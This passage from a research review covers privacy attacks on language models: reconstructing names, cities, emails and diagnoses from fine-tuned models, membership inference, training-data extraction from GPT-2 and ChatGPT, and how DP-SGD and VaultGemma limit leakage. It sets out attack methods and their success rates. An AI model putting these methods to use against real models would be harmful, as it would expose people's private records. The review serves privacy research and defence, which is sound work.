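In *R.R* (short for "recollect and rank"), Meng, Guo and colleagues (2025) improved the search for candidates. Their attacker gives the model the entire masked passage, so it can use the text on both sides of a gap, and asks it 40 times for each missing detail to repeat the passage with the gaps filled in. The researchers tested four open models with up to 8 billion parameters on court judgments, Enron emails and 1,500 synthetic texts from a privacy competition. The targets included dates, places and organizations as well as names.

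The table shows how often the top guess was right for the largest model, Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | Judgments | Emails | Synthetic texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue the text before the gap | 13.5% | 19.0% | 8.3% |
| Method of Lukas and colleagues | 13.2% | 19.1% | 11.7% |
| Recollection, ranked by the fine-tuned model alone | 25.6% | 33.0% | 28.6% |
| Recollection, ranked by plain subtraction | 19.7% | 27.2% | 19.0% |
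| Recollection, ranked by the adjusted score | 25.7% | 33.3% | 28.9% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from better candidates. Plain subtraction lowered accuracy for all four models on all three datasets, as one would expect if it discards useful information about which answers are plausible. Meng and colleagues therefore used an adjusted score:

score = (L − (Lᵣ + b)) / (Lᵣ + b)

Here L is the fine-tuned model's loss, the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it assigns to the tokens from the gap onwards. Lᵣ is the same quantity for the base model, and b is a constant. The attack selects the candidate with the lowest score. The base model has less influence as b grows.

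In the three-candidate example, counting only the diagnosis, high blood pressure has L = 1.20 and Lᵣ = 1.39, and the nerve disease has L = 2.81 and Lᵣ = 6.91. With b = 2, the value the researchers used for Llama 3.1 8B, the scores are −0.64 and −0.68, so the nerve disease narrowly ranks first because its score is lower. With b = 5, the scores are −0.81 and −0.76, and high blood pressure ranks first. The attacker can tune b on public data, but must retune it for each type of model.

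The adjusted score uses the base model to rank candidates, but the accuracy figures count every correct answer, including any the base model would also have got right. Meng and colleagues do not report how often the base models fill the same gaps correctly. Some gaps were probably easy. The attack did better on places than on people's names, which the researchers suspect is because a few large cities come up often, and the synthetic texts typically gave dates only as years. The judgments and the Enron emails are also public, so the base models may have been trained on them. A success rate of 33% therefore measures how much an attacker with the masked text can fill in, and the part that leaked through fine-tuning is smaller by an unknown amount.

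### From known conditions to unknown ones

*Fragments to Facts* (Rosenblatt, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who knows a few facts about a patient, in no particular order, but has no text from the patient's record. For example, the attacker might know that the patient has high blood pressure and takes beta blockers, and try to find out whether the patient's note also mentions another condition, such as osteoporosis. Each test is an attribute inference, and repeating it for many conditions would reconstruct the medical part of the record.

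The researchers fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to summarize conversations between doctors and patients. The training set had 948 records, and software reduced each one to a list of medical terms. The attacker writes a sentence that lists the known terms and gets the model's probability that a candidate term comes next. The simplest attack divides this probability by a shadow model's probability for the same term.

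At a threshold that flagged 2% of false candidates, this ratio attack found 9.5% of the true terms in the Qwen model, 5.3% in the Llama model and 2.9% in the Mistral model. Flagging terms at random would find 2%. An attacker who used the ratio attack on the Qwen model to test 50 conditions, exactly one of which was in the patient's note, could expect about one false alarm (49 × 0.02) and 0.095 correct flags. Most flags would therefore be wrong, though about one in eleven would be right, compared with one in 50 by chance.

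The attack worked far better on rare terms. In the Llama model, it found 17.5% of the terms that appeared only once in the training data, and 2.5% of the others. It did less well in a second experiment, which used criminal cases instead of medical notes, but it still beat chance and often flagged true terms at about twice the rate of false ones. Rosenblatt and colleagues suggest that legal terms are too common in the models' original training data to stand out.

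Medical correlation, for example between osteoarthritis and smoking, is an obvious rival explanation for any success. The shadow model should remove most of this effect, because it has learned from similar notes. The researchers were concerned that some would remain, and designed a second attack, PRISM, which also consults three general models that had no fine-tuning on the notes:

score = (p_world − (1 − m) · p_shadow) / m

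Here p_world is the candidate's average probability under the general models, and p_shadow is its probability under the shadow model. The weight m estimates the chance that the patient's record was in the training data, and it rises with the ratio from the simple attack.

When the ratio is large, m is close to 1 and the score is close to p_world. A term that the general models give a low probability then scores low, no matter how much fine-tuning raised its probability. This is consistent with PRISM finding only 2.8% of the rare terms in the Llama model but 5.6% of the common ones, again with 2% false alarms.

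It also means that PRISM favours terms that go together medically, the effect it was supposed to reduce. In two of the successes the researchers list, the attacks inferred atrial fibrillation for a patient whose known terms included chest pain, the blood thinner Coumadin and the heart drug Cardizem, and epilepsy for a patient with known seizures. A doctor could have made both guesses without the model. Rosenblatt and colleagues do not report an attack that used the general models alone, which would show how much of PRISM's success comes from such correlations.

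The ratio attack may reveal which terms the hospital's notes contain, but not which patient they belong to. The researchers took their false candidates from notes outside the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning makes a model more likely to produce any term in its training data, so a true term could stand out even if it appeared only in another patient's note. This effect would be strongest for rare terms, because the shadow model has hardly seen them.

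One of the study's own tests also supports this. On a Llama model fine-tuned for one pass over the data, the researchers replaced 75% of the attacker's known facts with wrong ones. PRISM's AUC, the probability that a random true term scores higher than a random false one, fell only from 0.68 to 0.65, where 0.5 is chance level. The ratio attack's AUC stayed at 0.54. Rosenblatt and colleagues conclude that the attacks are robust to an attacker's mistakes. But if the model had linked the terms to a particular patient, wrong facts about that patient should have lowered the AUC more. Drawing the false candidates from other patients' notes in the same training data would show whether the model had made that link.

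### Varying what the attacker knows

*Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) studies supervised fine-tuning, in which a model is trained on pairs of questions and answers. Companies commonly use this method to adapt a chatbot to their field. Furukawa and Oprea took real medical and legal questions from the online forum Reddit and assigned them to invented people, giving each person a name, email address, birth date and home city. They then extended each conversation with tasks that use these details, such as drafting an email to a doctor. Each person appeared in about 2.7 medical conversations on average. Because the people are invented, their details cannot have been in the base model's training data.

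The COVA attack changes two steps of the usual procedure. Standard methods for gathering candidates keep only the most likely beginnings, which can discard the right answer too early. For example, a model completing a date might assign a higher probability to "12/1" than to "12/3", even though "12/31" is the most likely full date. COVA keeps many more beginnings until it can compare complete answers.

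For cities and birth dates, COVA then takes each candidate's score and subtracts the score the same fine-tuned model gives that candidate when the question names nobody. This penalizes answers the model favors regardless of the person, and the attacker does not need the base model. With only a person's name, COVA found the right city within 50 guesses for 15.7% of people in the medical data, compared with 8.6% for the best standard method.

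The researchers compared six levels of attacker knowledge, all of which included the person's name. The table shows how often the right city was among the first 50 guesses for Qwen2.5 7B and the medical data. It leaves out New York and Los Angeles, which the base model suggested for almost everyone.

| What the attacker knows besides the name | Base model | Fine-tuned model | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
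| The record with personal details removed | 8.0% | 22.6% | 14.6 |
| The subject and format of the data | 7.6% | 22.3% | 14.7 |
| Demographic details | 12.4% | 20.9% | 8.5 |
| A short summary of the symptoms | 12.1% | 20.0% | 7.9 |
| A few keywords about the symptoms | 12.2% | 19.8% | 7.6 |
| Nothing | 11.1% | 15.7% | 4.7 |

The second row is the most informative. This attacker knew only the person's name and wrote a question about a generic complaint, such as a headache, in the style of the training data. The gain matched that of an attacker who had the person's entire record with the personal details removed. For cities, then, imitating the format of the training data helped more than knowing the person's symptoms. A company cannot rely on the secrecy of its customers' histories if an attacker can learn the format by using the chatbot.

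Email addresses leaked as well. Given only a name, the fine-tuned model produced the right address within 50 guesses for 15.9% of people in the medical data, and the base model did so for 7.9%. Someone could therefore have guessed about half of these addresses from the names, without the fine-tuned model. The gap between the models was proportionally smaller for cities in the legal data. Given a summary of the dispute, the fine-tuned model found the right city 36% of the time, and the base model about 32%.

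Furukawa and Oprea attribute the gain over the base model to memorization of these people, but some of it may come from the rest of the data. The researchers' program often made email addresses by adding digits and extra letters to names, and a model that learned this pattern from other people's addresses would also guess better for someone it had never seen. Learning the range of cities in the data would help in the same way. Running the attack on invented people whose conversations were not in the training data would separate the two effects.

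Birth dates show another weakness of using the base model as the baseline. When the attacker knew demographic details, which could include the person's age, the fine-tuned model found the right date within 50 guesses 1.5% of the time and the base model never did. Despite this small apparent leak, an attacker who knows a person's age would do better by trying 50 different dates from the matching year. That would succeed about one time in seven, or one time in fifteen if two years are possible.

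Larger models leaked more in this study. When the attacker had a summary of the symptoms and five guesses, fine-tuning lowered the success rate for email addresses by 0.6 percentage points in a model with 3 billion parameters, but raised it by 4.8 points in one with 7 billion and by 13.8 points in one with 14 billion.

### People inside and outside the training data

The problem of correlation is older than language models. *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (2022) examined models trained on tables of census and hospital data. Imputation, which means predicting a missing value from a person's other values without access to the model, was more accurate than three established attacks that queried the model and about as accurate as a fourth.

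In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) make a similar objection about text. They tested models trained on public web pages in 32 languages by giving them the 100 tokens before an email address or telephone number. The largest model completed 1.1% of the email addresses and 0.2% of the telephone numbers correctly. In the successful email cases, the prompt already contained about 90% of the address by the researchers' measure, compared with 50% in the failures. Many of the correct telephone numbers followed a fax number that differed by only a digit or two. When the researchers excluded prompts with such clues, the success rate fell to almost zero.

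Excluding addresses that are easy to guess gives a cautious estimate of memorization, because a model can memorize those too. The result shows that a correct answer is weak evidence of memorization if the question contains most of that answer. But it concerns huge public datasets, in which one address is a tiny part of the training data, so it does not show that a model fine-tuned repeatedly on a few thousand private records is equally safe.

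*Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) tested models fine-tuned on 26,306 real German hospital discharge summaries to write follow-up care plans. Names appeared in the summaries but not in the plans the models learned to write. When an attacker supplied the exact text that came before a name, Llama 3.1 8B correctly completed 13 names before fine-tuning and 8 afterwards, and Gemma 3 12B completed 51 before and 40 afterwards. The base models presumably inferred these names from the preceding text, so a researcher who tested only the fine-tuned models would have wrongly counted all 8 and 40 names as leaks from the records.

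The results for smaller models were less clear. When the attacker also supplied the first letter of each name, the number of correct completions by a Llama model with 1 billion parameters rose from 25 to 91 after fine-tuning, but the number of different names among them stayed at 15.

Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, found much more serious leakage. They continued the general training of Qwen3.5 9B on 378,035 notes about 26,948 patients from small family practices in the United States, with names left in. For each of six sensitive diagnoses, they compared four groups of 100 patients: those with and without the diagnosis whose notes were in the training data, and those with and without it whose notes were not. They matched the groups on age, sex and number of notes. They could therefore test directly whether the model reveals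 more about patients it was trained on than about similar patients it was not trained on.

An attacker who knew only public facts, such as a patient's age, occupation and number of children, did no better than chance. The attacker did better with the patient's name, date of birth, latest visit date, doctor and practice, which a billing clerk or someone in the same household might know. The attacker asked the model to write a note for that patient, and another model judged whether the note revealed the diagnosis. The AUC was 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV. Age and sex cannot explain these results, because the groups with and without each diagnosis were matched on them.

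In this setting, 96% of the generated notes contained passages copied from the patient's own notes. On average, a generated note drew on nearly three of the patient's notes, so a single answer could combine facts from different visits. The amount of copying overstates the harm, since 36% of the copied tokens were standard phrases, such as section headings and lists of symptoms the patient did not have.

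The difference between the two hospital studies may come partly from what the models learned to write. Ronaghi and colleagues trained their model to predict the notes, including the names and diagnoses, whereas the German models read the names but learned to write only treatment plans. Furukawa and Oprea put the personal details into the assistant's replies because supervised fine-tuning directly trains a model to reproduce the replies and not the questions. A hospital that trains a model to write complete notes therefore probably faces a higher risk than one that trains it to assign billing codes. The studies also differ in language, data and method of attack, so this comparison is only suggestive.

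### Laboratory attackers and real ones

Most of these attackers have more help than an outsider would. The attack by Meng and colleagues needs a masked copy of the training text, and its adjusted ranking also needs the base model. The attack by Rosenblatt and colleagues needs a shadow model trained on similar notes, which few people outside a hospital could build. The three main attacks since 2023 all use token probabilities, which many services hide or restrict, but restricting them does not always prevent the attack. Furukawa and Oprea also fine-tuned Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash through an interface that shows only the 20 most likely tokens at each step. Given just a name, they found the right email address within 50 guesses 13.2% of the time, compared with 5.5% before fine-tuning.

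The models are small by the standards of late 2026, mostly with 14 billion parameters or fewer, and the results may not hold for larger ones. Success rose with size in the experiments on invented people, but in the German hospital data the larger models completed more names even before fine-tuning, and training on the records did not consistently increase that number. The data also differ from ordinary private records. Court judgments and the Enron emails are public, and invented people have only the details and repetitions that the researchers gave them. Ronaghi and colleagues used real notes but selected patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis, to study the people whom disclosure could harm most.

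None of these studies documents harm to a person from a model in use. The researchers had the answers, but a real attacker with a list of 50 cities does not know which one is right, or whether any of them is. The damage an attack can do depends on whether the attacker can recognize the correct guesses. If 18% of the guesses are right and the attacker cannot tell which, most of what they believe about their victims is false. But an attacker can be nearly certain about a few people if the correct guesses also have the highest scores, because they can discard the rest. Lukas and colleagues reported only average success and left attacks that select the highest-scoring guesses to later research.

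## Measured effects of differentially private training

Most of the attacks on fine-tuned models described so far targeted models trained without differential privacy. Researchers have also attacked models trained with DP-SGD, the usual method of differentially private training, and measured how much the method reduces accuracy.

### How DP-SGD works

Ordinary training repeats one step many times. The program takes a batch of examples and computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which the model's error rises fastest. It then moves the weights a little in the opposite direction. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016) set out the private version of this step in the form that later work builds on:

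1. The program fills the batch at random, so that each example has the same small chance of being in it.
2. It computes a separate gradient g for each example and shrinks any that is longer than a limit C. The clipped gradient is g · min(1, C/‖g‖), where ‖g‖ is the length of g.
3. It adds up the clipped gradients, adds bell-curve noise with standard deviation σC to each coordinate, and divides by the expected batch size. The number σ is called the noise multiplier.
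4. It updates the weights with this noisy average, and a separate calculation, the accountant, adds the step's privacy cost to a running total.

Suppose a model has only two weights, currently 2 and 1, and that C = 1 and σ = 1. The batch has four hospital notes, one of them the schoolteacher's.

| Note | Gradient | Length | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | (0.6, 0) | 0.6 | (0.6, 0) |
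| Sprained ankle | (0.3, −0.4) | 0.5 | (0.3, −0.4) |
| Migraine | (0.1, 0.2) | 0.22 | (0.1, 0.2) |
| Schoolteacher's nerve disease | (3, 4) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) |
| Average | (1.0, 0.95) | | (0.4, 0.15) |

The teacher's note has a long gradient because the model predicts rare diseases badly, and without clipping that gradient would dominate the average. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 on the sum, which makes it 0.25 on the average. If the random draws shift the average by −0.3 and +0.2, the result is (0.1, 0.35). With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights move to 1.99 and 0.965.

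If the teacher's note had been missing, the average before noise would have been (0.25, −0.05). Someone who sees the result (0.1, 0.35) cannot tell which average it came from, because the noise could have produced it from either. Under the bell curve, this result is about 1.5 times as likely with her note as without it. Unusual draws of noise give larger ratios, which is why DP-SGD needs a δ above zero.

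The privacy accountant bounds how much these ratios can build up over thousands of training steps. Choosing batches at random lowers the bound because the attacker does not know which steps used the teacher's note. The bound holds even if the attacker sees the model after every step, although users normally see only the finished model.

Ordinary training often uses clipping, but *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* notes that it usually clips gradients after averaging them, which keeps training stable but does not limit any single example's influence enough. In the teacher's note example, clipping only the average would let the note move the result by about 0.9 instead of 0.25. Clipping each gradient separately is slower because standard software computes only the total for a batch. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide, calls computing per-example gradients the slowest part of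 DP-SGD.

### Secrets repeated up to fifty times

Noor, Lyu and Jiang tested how often a secret has to appear in the training data before an attacker can extract it (*Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, November 2026). They planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers among 75,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples. Each secret appeared 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 times. The attacker knew the text that came before the secret and asked the model to continue that text.

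The researchers trained four small models in three ways: normally, with clipping but no noise, and with DP-SGD at ε = 5 and δ = 10⁻⁵. One of the models was VaultGemma, which Google had already trained from scratch with DP on other data. The table shows the share of secrets that each model's most likely answer revealed, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Training | 5 copies | 10 copies | 20 copies | 50 copies |
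|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Normal | 16% | 64% | 95% | 100% |
| | Clipping only | 0% | 2% | 39% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Normal | 47% | 88% | 94% | 100% |
| | Clipping only | 5% | 41% | 93% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 1B | Normal | 0% | 1% | 8% | 62% |
| | Clipping only | 0% | 0.3% | 6% | 83% |
| VaultGemma 1B | Normal | 0% | 0% | 6% | 46% |
| | Clipping only | 0% | 0% | 0.3% | 45% |
| All four | DP-SGD, ε = 5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

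The attack almost never recovered secrets that appeared only once in the training data, so the surrounding text was rarely enough to reveal them. With ten copies, it recovered more than half of the secrets from two of the normally trained models. Clipping raised the number of copies the attack needed for both models, but it gave no protection at 50 copies and made Gemma 3 leak more. DP-SGD prevented every extraction, even when the attacker sampled ten random answers for each secret.

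Each group in the table contains different secrets, so some groups may have been harder to extract than others. To rule this out, the researchers repeated the test on Gemma 2 with the same 50 secrets at every frequency. The extraction rate rose from 0% with one copy to 36% with five and 90% with ten.

The apparent resistance of Gemma 3 and VaultGemma to extraction in the table depends on the training settings. All four models used the same low learning rate in those runs. In a second set of runs, with settings chosen to suit each model, normal training let the attacker extract 94% of the ten-copy secrets from Gemma 3 and 96% from VaultGemma. VaultGemma's earlier private training therefore did little to protect the data used in later training, as expected, since its guarantee covers only the original data. DP-SGD again prevented all extraction in the second set, at ε = 3, 5 and 8.

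### The cost in accuracy

Noor and colleagues also measured how well the models did the tasks they were trained for. The table compares normal training with DP-SGD at ε = 5, using the second set of runs, where the models performed better.

| Model | Sorting news by topic | Judging whether one sentence follows from another | Listing all personal details in a text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 90% → 76% | 80% → 47% | 95% → 46% |
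| Gemma 2 2B | 93% → 87% | 87% → 79% | 98% → 86% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 92% → 86% | 81% → 72% | 95% → 70% |
| VaultGemma 1B | 91% → 83% | 60% → 37% | 92% → 61% |

Random guessing would score 25% on the first task and 33% on the second, so the private version of VaultGemma barely learned the second task. Relaxing ε from 5 to 8 improved no score by more than about three percentage points, and most of the loss came from switching to DP-SGD.

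The differentially private version of Gemma 2, the largest of the four models, revealed none of the planted secrets but still listed the personal details perfectly in 86% of texts. A failure to learn therefore does not explain its result, though it could explain why some of the other models revealed no secrets.

### More protection than the theorem promises

The guarantee in this study covers one training example. For a secret in 50 examples, group privacy allows the probability of an output to change by a factor of e²⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁰⁸. Under the standard conversion, δ rises from 10⁻⁵ to 0.22 with three copies and exceeds 1 with four, so the guarantee no longer limits the output probabilities. The models revealed none of the secrets that appeared ten or more times, although the theorem did not rule out their revealing all of them.

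The gap exists partly because the theorem has to cover the worst case, in which an attacker watches every training step and the secret's gradient always has the maximum length and points in a direction that no other example affects. In the experiment, the attacker saw only the finished model's answers, and the gradients of the 50 copies were mixed with those of thousands of other examples.

The protection might not hold against a stronger attack. The attacker in the study collected eleven answers per secret and succeeded only if one contained the whole value. If a model produced a secret in 1% of its answers, ten random answers would miss it about 90% of the time. A real attacker could collect thousands of answers, or use token probabilities to rank a list of candidates, as most attacks on fine-tuned models do. The sample was also small. Each model had only 80 secrets with 50 copies each,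 and finding none of them is compatible with a true rate of up to about 4%.

The researchers also looked for weaker traces in the private models, using a membership test based on the models' probabilities, and it did no better than chance. This is reassuring, but the published score combines all the planted secrets, so it would hardly change if only the most repeated ones left a trace. Such scores also predict extraction poorly. In the models trained without noise, the best score ranked an extracted secret above a non-extracted one only 69% of the time, and the membership test did so 54% of the time, where chance is 50%.

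### Attackers who use probabilities

Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, tested private fine-tuning against a stronger attacker, who sees the model's probabilities. They mainly used Pythia 1B, an older model. Because its original training data are public, they could fine-tune it on similar text, such as other emails and books from the same sources, or on different text, such as German Wikipedia articles.

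The table shows the AUC of two membership inference attacks (0.5 is chance), averaged over datasets and four fine-tuning methods. In the simpler attack, the attacker compares the fine-tuned model only with the public base model. In the stronger one, the attacker also has a shadow model, fine-tuned on other examples from the same source.

| Attack | Private data | No DP | ε = 8 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
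| With shadow model | Similar to original data | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| With shadow model | Different | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| With base model | Similar to original data | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| With base model | Different | 0.88 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

At ε = 8, the simpler attack was close to chance, but the stronger one still worked fairly well. Marek and colleagues conclude that private data leak more if they resemble the original training data, even without overlap. Their evidence is mixed. The stronger attack's average scores for similar and different data differ by only 0.05, and when fine-tuning changes only the model's last layer, the attack scores higher on different data (0.87) than on similar data (0.70).

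The results at ε = 0.1 point to a problem with the measurements. If chance alone decides which examples go into the training data, ε = 0.1 limits the average AUC to about 0.53, or 0.55 if the guarantee covers adding or removing an example and the experiment swaps one for another. In the benchmark, the AUC averaged 0.64 for similar data, and single results were as high as 0.80. For full fine-tuning on books, the AUC was 0.75 at ε = 8 and 0.77 at ε = 0.1, although the guarantee at ε = 0.1 is far stricter.

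These numbers are too high to come from leakage within the privacy guarantee. The training and comparison examples may have differed from the start, or the training may not have satisfied the stated ε. The researchers also reported the best result over several attack settings, but a real attacker could not have known which setting was best. Running the attack on a model trained on neither group would show whether the groups differ. Until the cause is known, the 0.78 at ε = 8 may also be too high, and the benchmark does not support its recommendation to use ε below 0.1.

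The benchmark's extraction test fits the theory better. Its score, exposure, is the number of times the length of a candidate list must be halved to reach the rank the model gives the true secret. Random rankings have an average exposure of about 1.44, as did the private models at ε = 0.1. In their second set of runs, Noor and colleagues found average exposures of 1.47 to 1.65 with DP-SGD, compared with 2.5 to 9.0 after normal training.

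Private fine-tuning also left the original training data exposed. Marek and colleagues counted the passages from that data that Pythia could still reproduce after fine-tuning. With most fine-tuning methods, the count often stayed above 460 regardless of ε, and the most protective method reduced it only to about 430.

### A signal that remained in the losses

*Loss Landscape Poisoning* (Al Mamun, Doan and colleagues, June 2026) studied an attacker who supplies some of the training data and wants a secret from someone else's record. The attacker designs the supplied records to make the true secret stand out among similar values, so that the model memorizes it. The researchers planted 100 secrets and counted those that the model would produce more than half the time when given the right context. Without DP, the attack raised this number from 0 or 1 to between 54 and 100, depending on the model.

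The researchers then tested DP-SGD on GPT-2 Small, with a single nine-digit secret and an attacker who could also alter the training procedure. The model never produced the secret as its most likely answer. But when the researchers ranked candidate numbers by how the model's loss changed around each one, the secret sometimes came first. They concluded that DP-SGD as commonly used does not protect against such attacks.

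Their results by privacy level do not support this conclusion.

| ε | Model's loss on new text | Position of the secret |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.81 | Top 100, with a below-average score |
| 100 | 4.01 | Top 100, with a below-average score |
| 500 | 3.76 | Top 50 |
| Infinite (little noise) | 3.20 | Top 5 |
| Infinite (less noise) | 1.90 | First |
| Infinite (least noise) | 0.71 | First |

The secret ranked first only where ε was infinite, so the training had no privacy guarantee. At ε = 100 or 500, the guarantee is practically empty too. This leaves the row for ε = 10, where the guarantee covers one training record and the secret appears in one record. If the attacker had ranked all billion nine-digit numbers, chance alone would put the secret in the top 100 once in ten million attempts, and ε = 10 would allow a probability of at most 0.22%, plus δ. A place in the top 100 would then be strong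 evidence against the guarantee.

But the secret scored below the average of the other candidates, so the list was probably short, perhaps a few hundred numbers at most. A place in the top 100 of such a list is unremarkable. Al Mamun and colleagues do not give its length. They also report that the secret never reached the top 100 in models without the attack, which would be odd if the list was that short. The row for ε = 10 is therefore hard to interpret, but it does not show that the attack defeats DP.

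The differential privacy guarantee still holds when an attacker supplies some of the training records, because it compares training with and without the victim's record, and the attacker's records are the same in both cases. It does not hold if the attacker has enough control over training to leave out the noise.

The study shows that testing only what a model writes can miss a leak. With the least noise, the model never gave the secret as its most likely answer, yet the secret was easy to identify from the losses. Noor and colleagues' test, which used only the single most likely answer, would not have detected this leak. Anyone assessing a model trained with "DP-SGD" therefore needs the value of ε, because training with clipping and very little noise can also be called DP-SGD.

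In the study, adding enough noise for real protection also made this small model much worse at predicting text. Its loss was 4.81 at ε = 10, compared with about 0.7 with almost no noise. On average, it gave the correct next token a probability of about 1% instead of 50%.

### A model trained privately from the start

VaultGemma, released in September 2025, has one billion parameters. According to the technical report *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), the model was then the largest with public weights to be trained with DP from the beginning. Its guarantee is ε = 2 with δ = 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, and the unit of privacy is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, or several hundred words.

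Training took 100,000 steps, with about 518,000 sequences in each batch. The dataset has 13 trillion tokens, which would make about 12.7 billion sequences. Each sequence therefore had roughly a 1 in 24,500 chance of entering a given batch and was used about four times on average. The noise multiplier was only 0.61. If an attacker knew that a sequence was in a particular batch, that step alone would have an ε of about 11 at the same δ. Choosing batches at random brings the total ε for the whole run down to 2.

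Very large batches make the noise tolerable, because the amount added to the summed gradients does not depend on batch size, so its effect on the average shrinks as the batch grows. Noor and colleagues used batches of 64 in their first set of runs, and larger batches might have reduced the loss of accuracy.

McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, worked out how best to divide a fixed amount of computing between model size, batch size and number of steps. They trained models with 4.5 million to 778 million parameters at many noise levels and extrapolated from the results. For the same amount of computing, the best model with DP is typically at least ten times smaller than the best model without it, because the computing is better used on larger batches. Beyond some point, extra computing hardly helps unless the developer also has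 more data or accepts a larger ε.

The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3 1B, a model of the same size trained without DP, and with GPT-2, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions (ARC-Easy) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| Choosing a sensible ending (HellaSwag) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
| Social common sense (SIQA) | 46.2% | 49.3% | not given |
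| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

Google's researchers compare VaultGemma's performance to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. Part of the gap comes from VaultGemma's use of the data and design of the previous generation, Gemma 2. The results still fit Feldman's argument that models need to memorize rare examples. Scores fell by almost three quarters on trivia questions, which ask for facts that may appear only a few times in the training data, and by three percentage points on social common sense, which a model can learn from many texts.

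VaultGemma's text also contains more factual errors than Gemma 3 1B's. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) measured the factual accuracy of the models' answers. On science topics, VaultGemma averaged 39.5%, about the same as GPT-2 (39.1%) and below Gemma 3 1B (50.4%). On topics in artificial intelligence, VaultGemma scored 43.2%, compared with 27.7% for GPT-2 and 51.9% for Gemma 3 1B.

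To test for memorization, Sinha and colleagues took about a million passages from the training data, gave each model the first 50 tokens of a passage and checked whether it continued with the next 50. VaultGemma never reproduced those tokens, either exactly or with small differences. Every other Gemma model they tested reproduced some passages.

In *VaultGemma*, a blog post about the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) write that if a fact appears in only one sequence, the model "essentially does not know that fact". The formal guarantee is somewhat weaker. With ε = 2, the chance of guessing one of ten equally likely diagnoses could rise from 10% to as much as 74%, while the chance of guessing a random six-digit number stays below one in 100,000.

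A differential privacy guarantee depends on the unit it protects. Sinha and colleagues use the sequence as the unit and count each copy separately, but a long document fills several sequences, and some documents appear in the training data up to seven times. For a sequence that appears seven times, the guarantee weakens to ε = 14 and a δ of about 2 × 10⁻⁵, which provides almost no assurance that a diagnosis in it stays private. Sinha and McKenna recommend making the person the unit where possible, but developers rarely know whose data they have when the text comes from the web.

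Protecting only listed secrets reduces model performance less than full differential privacy does. With the method by Ganesh and colleagues, the model's test loss was about 7.5% lower than with DP-SGD on the whole dataset.

### Use by the leading laboratories

Searches have found no flagship model that a leading laboratory trained with differential privacy. Google has published the most about its own use of the method. Google Research's *Differentially private machine learning at scale with JAX-Privacy* presents a free software library for private training and cites VaultGemma as a notable example of a language model trained with it. VaultGemma is far smaller and weaker than the models Google sells.

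For VaultGemma, Google disclosed ε, δ, the unit of privacy, the batch size, the amount of noise and the weights. It described the training data only in broad terms, as web pages, code and scientific articles. Outsiders can therefore calculate the guarantee for a fact that appears in a given number of sequences, but cannot look up how often a particular person's details appear.

Marek and colleagues explain that they could not run their benchmark on closed models such as GPT-4 or Gemini because the companies do not disclose the training data, provide detailed token probabilities, or let customers fine-tune the models with differential privacy. Outsiders can read token probabilities from models with public weights, such as Llama, but the developers of these models do not disclose the training data either.

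A company may use DP for some part of its training even though there is no public example. But the bounds on extraction depend on ε, δ and the unit of privacy, so users cannot calculate a guarantee unless the company publishes all three.

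## Findings on models in public use

If a commercial model has no published privacy guarantee, outsiders can find out what it reveals about people only by attacking it. Some researchers have tried to extract personal details from the training data. Others have given models public posts and asked about the person who wrote them, which can work even if the model has memorized nothing about that person.

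### Personal details from the training data

In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues generated 600,000 texts with GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained on web pages. They picked out 1,800 that looked memorized and, with OpenAI's help, checked them against the training data. They found copied text in 604. Of these, 46 named people outside news stories and 32 gave contact details, half of them for private individuals.

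*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) reports that a prompt that disrupted ChatGPT's conversational style made it repeat training data 150 times as often as in normal use. About 17% of the replies the researchers tested contained memorized personal details. OpenAI had not disclosed the training data, so the researchers compared the replies with a large collection of web text they had gathered themselves. They could not count memorized text missing from this collection.

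Both attacks used large numbers of random samples, because a model's most likely answer can omit what it has memorized. Suppose a telephone number takes three tokens, and at each step the model gives the right token a probability of 40% and a wrong one 45%. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token, never produces the number. Random sampling produces it 0.4³ = 6.4% of the time, so 50 samples have a 96% chance of including it at least once.

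An attacker who has sampled a private fact from a model still has to recognize it among the other samples. How often a sample appears can mislead, since a number made of three wrong tokens with a probability of 45% each would appear about 9% of the time. Extraction attacks therefore usually generate candidates and then rank them by other criteria, as the attacks on fine-tuned models do. In *Bag of Tricks for Training Data Extraction from Language Models*, Yu, Pang and colleagues (2023) tested variations of both steps on a small open model and found that previously overlooked choices greatly improved the results.

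### Whole books from commercial models

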